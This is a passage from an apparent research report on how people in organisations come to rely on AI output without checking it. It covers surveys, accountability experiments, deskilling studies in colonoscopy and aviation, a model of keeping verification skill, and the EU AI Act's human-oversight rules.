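In Dell'Acqua's model, algorithm aversion improves decisions because people who underrate the AI make the effort to find the right answer. This result depends on his assumption that effort always succeeds, which he made to keep the mathematics simple. The assumption did not hold for the recruiters. Even those whose AI was always right followed it only about 85% of the time, although he had told them it was right in more than 99% of cases.

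Managers who judge a tool by the errors that staff report can be misled, because the team that checks least will probably report the fewest errors. The organisation may then use the tool more widely because of that team's record.

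## Which conditions in an organisation make unchecked reliance likely?

Managers also shape how carefully people check. Heavy workloads and output targets leave less time to check, and pressure to use AI can make an unchecked output look like good performance. Checks can lapse when nobody is clearly responsible for the final one, or when staff use AI without their managers' knowledge or permission. They can also lapse when nobody records which text or decision came from AI, or when the person who accepted a wrong output never learns it was wrong.

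Researchers have tested only a few of these conditions directly, mostly on students. The evidence for the rest comes from surveys, interviews and cases where organisations got into trouble.

### What employees admit to

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of employees who use AI have relied on its output without evaluating it. The University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the study. The sample included 32,352 workers (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025, *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*), and the fieldwork ran from November 2024 to January 2025 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*).

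The researchers asked, "At your work, how often have you…", and listed several behaviours. The 66% are the respondents who gave any answer except "never".

| Behaviour | Never | Rarely | Sometimes to very often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put less effort into work, knowing they could rely on AI | 28% | 21% | 51% |
| Relied on AI output without evaluating it | 34% | 24% | 42% |
| Avoided revealing that they had used AI | 39% | 19% | 42% |
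| Made mistakes in their work due to AI | 44% | 25% | 31% |
| Presented AI-generated content as their own | 45% | 16% | 39% |

The question also doesn't measure what was at stake. Someone who once used a chatbot's suggested meeting title without thinking about it would give the same answer as someone who occasionally pastes a chatbot's figures into a contract bid without reading them.

People may not know how carefully they check, either, as the pilots' answers about the false fire warning showed. Gillespie and colleagues suspect their figures are too low, because people dislike admitting to bad behaviour even in an anonymous survey. Employees also cannot report mistakes they don't know about.

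Differences between groups are hard to interpret for the same reason. Employees with AI training reported more complacent or inappropriate use than those without (63% against 46%), and a difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often people used AI. Trained employees also reported more critical engagement with AI. Training may make people overconfident, but it may also teach them to notice when they haven't checked an output.

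KPMG, which also sells advice on managing AI, helped fund the survey. The university team says it worked independently, and the detailed results are public. A sponsor can still influence which figures get the most publicity, even if nobody distorts the data. For example, "Two thirds have relied on AI without checking" attracts more attention than "42% do so at least sometimes".

A smaller but more detailed study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025), collected 936 real examples from the jobs of 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at least weekly. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported more. Microsoft sells AI tools, so commercial interest can hardly explain a result that makes them look risky.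 But these are also self-reports, and the direction of cause is unclear. People may give the AI easy tasks, feel confident in it for that reason, and think less because the tasks need little thought.

### Targets and workload

The best evidence that workload matters comes from the experiments on automation complacency described earlier, in which people monitored a system less closely when other tasks competed for their attention. Evidence from offices is thinner. A sales worker in Lee and colleagues' study said that missing a daily quota could mean losing the job, which left little room to think about the AI's results. Gillespie and colleagues found that employees who felt more strain at work reported more complacent use of AI. The correlation was 0.31, so strain is associated with only about a tenth of the variation in complacent use, and some of the strain may come from mistakes people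 made with AI.

A target can leave staff too little time for proper checking, even if nobody intends it to. Suppose a council officer writes 20 letters in a seven-hour day, or one every 21 minutes. With AI, a draft takes one minute and a proper check takes ten, so she could finish about 38. Her manager sees that drafting is now about 20 times faster and sets a target of 70, believing this is cautious. She then has six minutes per letter, so she can meet the target only by cutting each check to five minutes.

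Checking AI work properly can take up much of the time that AI saves. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), an interview study, one software practitioner described going through AI output line by line because "I'm accountable for it". This participant found the work harder with AI, partly because being able to do more made them feel they had to. Interviews can't show how common this experience is, but they do show how a careful employee can look slow beside a careless one.

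Pressure of this kind may also affect similar employees very differently. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who decide how much to hand over to AI and how hard to check it, while their institution judges them by results. In the model, tiny differences in the ability to check can lead to sharply different behaviour. For example, suppose that a check is worth an analyst's time only if it catches at least 78% of errors. An analyst whose checks catch 80% does them all, while a colleague whose checks would catch 75% does none, so a five-point difference in skill leads to an 80-point difference in errors caught. The colleague is neither lazy nor biased, and general advice to be careful would not address the reason she doesn't check. This result is theoretical and depends on workers weighing effort against benefit more exactly than most people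 do.

### Pressure to use AI

Some employers now tell staff to use AI or reward them for it. Accenture, a large consultancy, has reportedly begun to count staff use of its internal AI tools in promotion decisions, according to the Australian Computer Society. Such a measure doesn't distinguish good use from bad, so an employee who spends an hour finding out that an AI answer is wrong and then writes her own may score lower than one who pastes the answer in without checking it.

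Staff can also feel pressure to use AI without being told to. Almost half of employees (48%) told Gillespie and colleagues that they worried about being left behind if they did not use AI at work. The researchers' statistical model suggests that the factors that encourage employees to use AI differ from those that encourage them to use it carefully. Employees used AI more often where they saw an AI strategy, a culture that favoured it and support for learning about it. They engaged with it more critically where they saw rules and monitoring, though that link was weak. Employees who trusted AI more engaged with it less critically.

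All these answers came from the same people at the same time, so someone who is careful by nature may simply be more aware of the rules. An order to use AI could plausibly make people check less, but the survey doesn't show whether it does. Testing this would require comparing staff with and without such an order.

### Who owns the final check?

Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, surveyed 1,534 Microsoft employees about what they valued in human colleagues and in AI. When respondents explained their ratings of AI on qualities such as owning the outcome, 59% said that accountability had to stay with people. But even when employees agree that a person should answer for work done with AI, it may be unclear which person, and an organisation with several reviewers can easily end up with none who feels responsible.

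Skitka et al. (2000), *Automation bias and errors*, tested whether a second person helps. In the experiment, 48 students working alone and 48 pairs did the simplified flying task described earlier, with the same kind of fallible computer. In each pair, one student flew and the other was co-pilot, and the experimenters told both that they were responsible for monitoring. According to Skitka's report to NASA, pairs did no better than individuals, and participants on average followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions and missed 1.85 of the six unflagged events.

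Two independent checkers should have done much better. If each person misses about 31% of unflagged events, both should miss the same event only about 10% of the time. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, which may explain part of the result. But a second reader in an office usually has other work too, so the extra task may make the experiment more realistic.

The experimenters also varied what they told the students. Those who learned about the two kinds of error people make with automation followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction had no clear effect (3.31), and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one on the screen. None of these changes reduced the number of events that students missed.

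Accountability had more effect, at least in some experiments. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that students made fewer such errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This suggests that the effect depends on what people must answer for, since an employee whose manager asks only about speed has little reason to slow down. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless they were accountable for their performance.

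In *Automation Bias*, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance in a simulator. An experimenter's questions may have added little pressure, because pilots already know that their own lives depend on their work. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But the researchers noticed this only when they went back over the data, and it may be that careful people both check more and feel more accountable.

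The evidence that accountability helps is therefore moderately good for students in short experiments and weak for professionals. The example of lawyers, who answer personally for what they file, shows that accountability is not enough by itself, though it may still be necessary. In the first of Skitka's experiments, students who felt that the computer let them offload responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66 among 39 people. They reported this feeling after the task, so some may have been excusing their mistakes.

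An employer's approval of a tool can also make unchecked reliance more likely. *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026) examines an AI assistant that answered employees' questions for a multinational's human resources department. The paper argues that employees who get fluent answers through an approved system may trust the institution instead of checking the answers. They may think the company has vouched for an answer, while the company thinks they will check it. The study did not measure how often this happened.

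People seem to check AI output when they expect somebody to challenge them. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), an interview study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, a sales and marketing lead said that even output that seemed "quite correct" needed research to find reference points to defend it with. If that holds more widely, internal documents that nobody is likely to question are at more risk of going unchecked than client work. West Midlands Police's report, for instance, began as advice for a closed meeting.

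### Use that managers don't know about

In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 56% of AI users had used AI tools at work without knowing whether they were allowed to. Rule-breaking, such as putting company information into public tools, was most common among employees whose organisation had banned generative AI.

| Employer's position on generative AI | Employees reporting such behaviour |
|---|---|
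| Banned it | 67% |
| Has a policy to guide its use | 56% |
| Employee is unsure | 38% |
| No policy | 33% |

Gillespie and colleagues conclude that outright bans may be ineffective, but this is a risky inference from these figures. One of the behaviours counted is contravening policies or guidelines, which employees can hardly do where none exist. The percentages also cover only employees who use AI. Suppose 80 of an employer's 100 staff use AI, and a ban persuades 65 of them to stop. Most of the remaining 15 will be breaking the rules, so the percentage of users who do so will be high even though the ban worked on most people. A ban could still make the remaining use more dangerous if it drives that use out of sight, as may have happened at West Midlands Police.

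Staff may also hide AI use that their organisation permits. Choudhuri and colleagues cite research in which others saw people who disclosed using AI as less trustworthy or less competent. The colleague who receives the work needs to know that AI was used, but disclosing this can harm the sender's reputation.

A more recent survey suggests that concealment is declining. WalkMe, a software company, commissioned a poll of 2,037 working adults in the United States, which Fortune (2026) reported in August. The share who admitted to passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026. People may have become more open, or they may now find AI text so ordinary that they no longer think of using it as passing it off. WalkMe's customers are companies that want staff to use software, and the poll covers only one country, so its results can't be treated as an update to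 the Melbourne figures.

### No record of what came from AI

The case for keeping records of AI use rests mostly on failures such as the one at West Midlands Police, where it took weeks to trace the error to Copilot. Records could also prevent errors, since a reader who knows that a reference list came from an LLM has a reason to look up the references. No experiment in real offices seems to have tested whether they do.

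A log of AI use might show that Copilot wrote a paragraph on Tuesday, but not whether anybody compared the paragraph with its source. Choudhuri and colleagues note that a record of what a system did can't recover human judgment that nobody put into words.

Without records, colleagues have to guess, and surveys of "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks substance, depend on their guesses. In a survey by the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab, 40% of 1,150 US desk workers said they had received workslop in the past month (*Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions*). The Decoder reports that 40% of it came from colleagues at the same level, 18% went from staff up to managers and 16% went from managers down to staff. In BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, 53% of employees admitted sending it at least some of the time.

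BetterUp estimates that workslop costs a company with 10,000 employees $9 million a year. That is $186 a month for each of the 40% who receive it, based on their estimate that each instance takes nearly two hours to deal with. But AB Magazine quotes one of the researchers as saying that this is only about 20 minutes more than if the sender had not used AI. If recipients would have spent the rest of that time on the colleague's work anyway, the extra cost is about $1.5 million a year. BetterUp's pages also give different sample sizes, one of which is 1,004.

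Even accurate figures would not measure overreliance, because recipients can report only the poor work they noticed. In those cases the recipient's check worked, though it took time that the sender had saved. An invented reference that nobody noticed would not appear in the survey.

### No news of errors

People can't learn from errors they never hear about, but knowing that a tool makes mistakes isn't enough either. Students in the first of Skitka's experiments thought about 82% of the computer's instructions were right, when 94% were, yet they still followed about two thirds of the wrong ones. Those with lower estimates followed fewer wrong instructions. A general sense that a tool is fallible seems to help a little, but people still don't know which instructions to doubt.

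The organisations behind Robodebt and Horizon had reasons to keep news of errors from spreading. Such news can also fail to spread when nobody is hiding it, for example when a client corrects a figure by phone and nobody tells the person who accepted the original figure.

Organisations sometimes learn about errors in their work from outsiders. In 2026 the consultancy EY withdrew a 2025 report on loyalty schemes after GPTZero found that more than 70% of the report's 27 citations were made up or wrong, according to ACS. By then *The Canberra Times* had already mentioned the report in a news story.

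Surveys of employers provide little evidence on whether people learn that AI outputs they accepted were wrong. Gallagher, an insurance broker whose business depends on companies worrying about risk, asked 1,250 organisations in four countries about AI. Fewer than half had a plan for responding to AI incidents, according to HCAMag's *Employers warned about overreliance on AI as safeguards lag*. The same article cites a figure from the software firm SAS and the research company IDC that 38% of government organisations are "overrelying" on AI, meaning that they use it without enough safeguards. That figure doesn't measure how often people accept wrong outputs.

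### When colleagues seem not to check

An organisation can also drift into unchecked reliance because its members copy one another. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) explores this by simulating 400 people who each face 100 tasks. For every task, a simulated person can work alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked or verify it. They usually pick the option they expect to give the best result for the effort, given how much they trust the AI, and then adjust that trust based on the outcome. They learn how good the answer was only if they verified it. If they accepted it unchecked, they get a weaker signal of its quality, biased towards optimism.

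Biswas then lets people see what their contacts do. Accepting an answer unchecked becomes more attractive the more of their contacts did so on the previous task. In one setting, when 80% of someone's contacts accepted unchecked, the appeal of accepting rises by 0.24, on a scale where a right answer is worth 1. That multiplies the odds of accepting rather than verifying by about 11.

Biswas measures overreliance as an average score over everyone's tasks. Accepting an unchecked answer adds 1 point if the answer is wrong, half a point if it is partly right and nothing if it is right. With a poor AI and hard tasks, people's influence on one another raised the score from about 0.30 to 0.51, and the share of tasks on which they verified the answer fell from 29% to under 1%. With a better AI, the score on hard tasks was about 0.12 when people did not influence one another.

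Contact between colleagues did not in itself increase overreliance, which stayed at about 0.30 when people only learned from others' experiences with the AI, even though they came to trust it to a similar degree. Overreliance rose when seeing others accept answers unchecked made people more inclined to do the same. Biswas also tried making verification visible, and everyone ended up verifying, but this influence was more than three times as strong as the harmful one it replaced. Reducing the effort of checking by three quarters raised verification only from 4% to 12%. Easier checks clearly helped in the maze experiments, but those participants worked alone and had nobody to copy.

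The simulation shows that copying could produce widespread overreliance without any change in the tool or in people's abilities. Biswas did not fit the model to data and presents the results as hypotheses to test, so they are not evidence that this happens in real organisations. Colleagues also seldom see one another skip a check. They are more likely to notice how fast somebody's work arrives, so overreliance might spread through pressure to keep up. People who hide their AI use would also be harder to copy. Even so, 63% of the AI users in the Melbourne survey had seen or heard of people using AI inappropriately at work.

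### Comparing organisations

Hardly any of this research compares one organisation with another. Gillespie and colleagues found no differences between industries in complacent or inappropriate use after adjusting for how often people used AI. Working conditions may matter less than they seem to, or they may vary as much within industries as between them. A survey of individuals across 47 countries can't settle this, because it rarely includes enough people from any one employer.

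The nearest thing to a comparison comes from the military. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, contrasts the US Army's Patriot air-defence system with the Navy's AEGIS. The Army left more to the automation, while the Navy put more weight on human judgment. Patriot units shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But an AEGIS ship had shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, after its crew misread data that correctly showed the aircraft climbing. The two services also differ in equipment and missions, so their records can't isolate the effect of how each organised its crews.

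A better study might take 40 branches of one company that use the same tool for the same work. Researchers would randomly choose which branches got a higher output target or a named person for the final check, and independent reviewers would look for errors in a sample of finished documents. Random choice matters because employers that set harsh targets probably differ from others in many ways, including how much their staff care about the result. Large employers could run such a study with documents they already have, but an employer that found a high rate of accepted errors would have little reason to publish the study.

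## Does relying on AI weaken the ability to check it?

Most of the people described so far could have caught the error if they had checked properly, but that may no longer be true after an organisation has relied on AI for years. Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a system now does the work that kept it in practice. It matters when it reduces an organisation's verification capacity, which is its people's ability to detect a given kind of error without the automated aid.

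The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial control rooms in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). A company automates a process and leaves the operator to monitor it, and to take over or call a more experienced colleague when something goes wrong. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault, but Bainbridge noted that physical skills deteriorate when people don't use them. Experienced operators could move a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing back and forth around the target. An operator who has only watched for years may therefore perform like a beginner when a fault forces her to take over.

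The same could happen to the analyst who uses an LLM to summarise contracts. If she rarely reads a contract herself, she may catch fewer errors when she checks the summaries. Checking then becomes less useful, which gives her another reason to skip it.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The closest test in real work comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The system switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in roughly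 the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it doesn't show that the doctors lost skill, because other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have looked more quickly. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

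Detection on AI days was also lower than expected. In an earlier trial, this system raised detection by about 20%, which would have taken the Polish doctors from 28.4%, their rate before AI was introduced, to about 34%. With AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients. Lost skill could lower detection on AI days too, since the doctor still has to look, but a change in patients or pace explains the result at least as well.

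The five women among the doctors accounted for about two thirds of the fall in detections. Their detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. Rates that start unusually high often drop back without any particular cause.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but made less effort. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused without the AI. The researchers also argue that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in a few months. They use this to rule out ordinary drift over time, but it counts just as much against lost skill. The difference matters to employers because a reminder might restore effort, but restoring a skill takes training.

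### Did other studies find the same?

In a reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and two co-authors called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials. In a review of AI in diagnosis published a year later, Sánchez found direct evidence of deskilling only in that study.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a rougher measure that doesn't require laboratory analysis of the tissue.

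| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment, neither group's unaided detection had changed significantly. But the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, and the inexperienced doctors had almost a year and a half more practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

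Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, the effect might be temporary. An organisation whose AI fails is closer to the Polish situation, since its staff were using the tool until it failed.

A third study counts against this explanation. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes 53 doctors who did 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some with AI and some without. Their detection without AI did not decline even though AI remained in use, and those who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result but notes that the study covered one centre and that some of the researchers had developed the AI system.

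None of the three studies seems to have had a comparison group of doctors who never worked with AI. Until one does, the evidence on deskilling in colonoscopy is mixed, and the Polish figures are a reason for concern rather than an estimate of how much skill doctors lose by using AI.

### What happens to pilots

Airlines have used automation for much longer. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) summarises several studies of pilots' skills. In one, Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand. Recent flying practice predicted their performance better than total flight experience or time since flight school. An earlier simulator study by Ebbatson and colleagues also linked manual handling to recent flying.

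Pilots who often fly by hand may do so partly because they are good at it, so these studies can't show how much skill a given pilot loses by stopping. But the studies do suggest that long experience is not enough to keep a skill sharp. Employers may forget this when they rely on a senior person to catch the AI's mistakes.

Bainbridge's warning about physical skills may apply even more to cognitive ones. Casner and colleagues found that pilots who rely on automation retain manual control better than the cognitive skills needed to fly by hand. A review by Arthur and colleagues likewise found that unused skills fade faster in tasks that are cognitive or demand accuracy than in physical ones. Checking a legal brief or a set of accounts is almost entirely cognitive work.

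### Learning a skill with AI

New staff may never acquire the skill that an experienced colleague could lose. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 software developers who had to write two short programs using Trio, a code library new to them. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant capable of writing the whole solution. Afterwards everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

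The developers with AI scored about 50% on average and those without it about 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where the research took place. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes faster, but that difference could easily be chance. The score gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing faults in code, the skill a person needs to check an AI's programs. Shen and Tamkin think this is because developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. They had not planned to compare question types, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the overall gap.

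They also watched recordings of how participants used the assistant.

| What the developer did with the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Let it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
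| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The lowest scores came from people who used the AI to check their work. They may have learned little because the AI found their mistakes for them, or they may have turned to it because they were already struggling. The groups are also very small. But the table suggests why a junior employee with a deadline might choose a poor way of using AI, since the fastest one was also among the worst for learning.

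The quiz came minutes after the task, so the trial doesn't show whether the gap would last for months or whether the AI group would catch up with more practice. The assistant used GPT-4o, which is now old, but a newer model that needs fewer instructions might leave the developer with even less to think about.

Other experiments found that AI can help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), one study session raised students' scores on a test taken without AI by about one standard deviation. Students who could use AI while studying gained about a quarter more, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. Some students broke the rules on the first test, but the gain remained without them.

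*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews such experiments, including one by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. A standard GPT-4 tutor raised their maths practice scores by 48% but lowered their scores by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and caused no detectable loss in the exam. Fan thinks the results depend on whether the person or the AI does the thinking, but cautions that no experiment has directly randomised who does it. Researchers can assign people a tool that gives hints, but people decide for themselves whether to think about them.

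Good work done with AI is weak evidence of what staff could do alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people did better with AI than after losing it. Without AI, those who had earlier asked for its help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, though weaker puzzle-solvers may have been more likely to ask. A firm could miss such a gap for years while senior staff who trained before AI are still there to catch errors.

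### Why a better checker can leave weaker people

Gan and Gan, an economist and an AI safety researcher, offer a mathematical model of why a sensible organisation might let its staff's skill decline. In the model, staff and an automated checker look for the same kind of error, such as a fault in a software update. Each contributes evidence, and the evidence adds up:

share of errors caught = Φ(√(0.25 + K + G) − 1.645)

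K is the staff's skill at this task, and G is the evidence from the checker, which is zero when the checker is down. The 0.25 is what people could detect without special training. The 1.645 keeps false alarms at 5%, because a reviewer could otherwise catch every error by rejecting everything. Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the result into a share between 0 and 100%.

Extra staff skill adds less when the checker is good. Suppose training raises skill (K) from 1 to 2. With no checker, the share of errors caught rises from 30% to 44%. With a weak checker (G = 2.25), it rises from 59% to 68%. With a strong one (G = 16), it rises only from 99.4% to 99.6%, which would probably not justify the cost of a training course.

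In Gan and Gan's illustration, staff also lose 15% of their skill each period unless they renew it through training or by doing some routine work by hand, which is slower than leaving it to the AI. In the long run, the checker is down a fifth of the time, usually in long spells. The organisation knows all this, bears the full cost of missed errors, and chooses the amount of practice and training that costs least overall.

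| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These numbers are illustrative because Gan and Gan chose the inputs rather than estimating them from a real organisation. The 21.5% figure is therefore not an estimate of the share of errors that staff will catch when a real AI tool fails. The useful result is that the organisation with the strong checker does best in normal times and worst when the checker first fails, then recovers most of the difference as staff retrain.

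The strong checker is still better in this example. Over a long history that includes the failures, the organisation using it misses 8.8% of errors, against 15.0% with the weak one. The danger is errors that occur mainly during failures, as when one software change both disables the checker and introduces faults. An organisation that bears only part of the harm also keeps less skill. With the medium checker and 30% of the harm, it catches only 23% of errors when the checker first fails, against 50% if it bears all the harm. In Robodebt and Horizon, much of the harm fell on people outside the organisation.

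The pattern depends on the checker substituting for human skill, so that a better checker makes that skill less useful. Some tools make skill more useful, because only an expert can interpret what they flag. Skill might also fade more slowly than in the model, or exercises that take little effort might preserve it. The evidence from colonoscopy and aviation can't settle these questions, as Gan and Gan acknowledge.

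The model also assumes that everyone knows when the checker has stopped working. When an LLM starts missing a new kind of error, staff get no notice, so they would have no reason to begin retraining. Gan and Gan suggest testing the checker regularly on new cases to reveal such failures.

### Rules that require practice

Some regulators set minimum practice requirements instead of leaving them to the employer. In the United States, a licensed nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before returning. Operators also take a yearly operating test and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary. An airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90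 days.

These rules mostly measure activity. Three landings show that a pilot has landed recently, but not that she would notice a faulty instrument. The reactor operators' yearly test comes closer to measuring skill, though it can't show how quickly that skill fades between tests. Gan and Gan would base the minimum skill level on the share of errors that people must be able to catch unaided and how long they must be able to do so. If skill fades by 10% a period and retraining takes four periods to help, then on the day the checker fails, staff need about 37% more skill than the minimum.

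Encouraging people to practise a skill may achieve little if nobody measures how often they do. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, citing a rise in handling errors. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was poorly equipped to determine how often pilots did so.

An office could copy the reactor rules by having staff check some documents without AI and testing them on documents with planted errors. But small changes in skill are hard to measure. Gan and Gan estimate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases could show that a team was far below the required standard, but not that it had lost one period's worth of skill.

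### Which skills are worth keeping?

An organisation is not always worse off when its staff lose a skill. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study under the same title, prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and can give more attention to the rest, such as examining blind spots or deciding what to do about a growth. The Polish results fit this to some extent, because the average number of advanced adenomas that doctors found hardly changed (0.062 per patient before and 0.063 after). But these growths were so rare that the true rate could have risen or fallen by half.

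Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI in medicine with calculators and autopilots. Calculators support their case because few people still need long division, but autopilots support it less well because regulators still require airline pilots to practise landings. They say that reallocation becomes unsafe when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need if the automation is absent, degraded or misleading. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI and scheduling regular work with the AI off, so they disagree less with those who worry about deskilling than it first appears.

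An organisation can probably lose a skill without much harm if another good check remains that doesn't depend on it. For example, a policy team that forgets how to compile a bibliography by hand can still look up each reference in a library catalogue. It can also do without a skill if the work can safely wait until the tool returns or outside help arrives. Gan and Gan add that staff can sometimes make up for lost skill by flagging more cases for a second look. In their illustration, allowing false alarms in 20% of sound cases instead of 5% raises the share of errors caught from 21.5% to 50.6% when the strong checker fails.

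These fallbacks help only if someone notices that the tool has failed. When a tool can be wrong without warning and the work can't wait, staff need to stay able to judge the output themselves, unless nobody could check that kind of output even with practice. They may not need to keep doing all the work by hand. A lawyer might stay good at spotting misread precedents by studying planted mistakes, without drafting every brief herself. Simulation with deliberate practice has worked better than traditional clinical training for some medical skills, but researchers would have to test task by task whether such exercises can replace years of ordinary work.

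## Does requiring a human reviewer prevent the harm?

Laws on automated decisions often rely on human oversight, meaning that a person can review, correct or stop a system's output. The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on this, and data protection law in the EU and the UK treats a decision differently when a person takes a real part in it. These rules protect people only if the reviewer catches errors, and the experiments described earlier give some reason to doubt that reviewers do.

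### What the EU's AI Act requires

The Act places duties on providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and on deployers, the organisations that use them. Article 4 originally required both to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". EU lawmakers weakened this duty in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires organisations to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but not to guarantee any particular level in any individual. The European Commission had wanted to drop the duty on organisations altogether, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

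Articles 14 and 26 cover only "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under the amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they must also be able to keep in mind the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. Awareness is a fairly weak remedy, since students in Skitka's flying experiment who had learned about such errors still followed more than two of the six wrong instructions.

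Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, deployers must assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers can organise their own resources, and the article sets no minimum time per case. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires two people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it, although governments can exempt the police and border authorities. Separate confirmation matters because Skitka's pairs, who worked side by side, did no better than individuals.

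| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 4, AI literacy | 2 February 2025 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for listed uses such as recruitment, credit checks and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

So in December 2026, only the literacy duty applies. National authorities have been able to enforce it since August, but only in countries that have set one up, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The high-risk rules will not apply to systems already on the market when the rules start unless their design changes significantly, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

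Even then, the oversight articles would not cover most of the LLM failures in this report. A chatbot that helps to write a consultancy report or a legal brief is not normally a high-risk system, however much harm its errors do. An employer that used a general chatbot to screen job applicants would probably be covered, and might also take on the provider's duties because it had changed the system's intended purpose.

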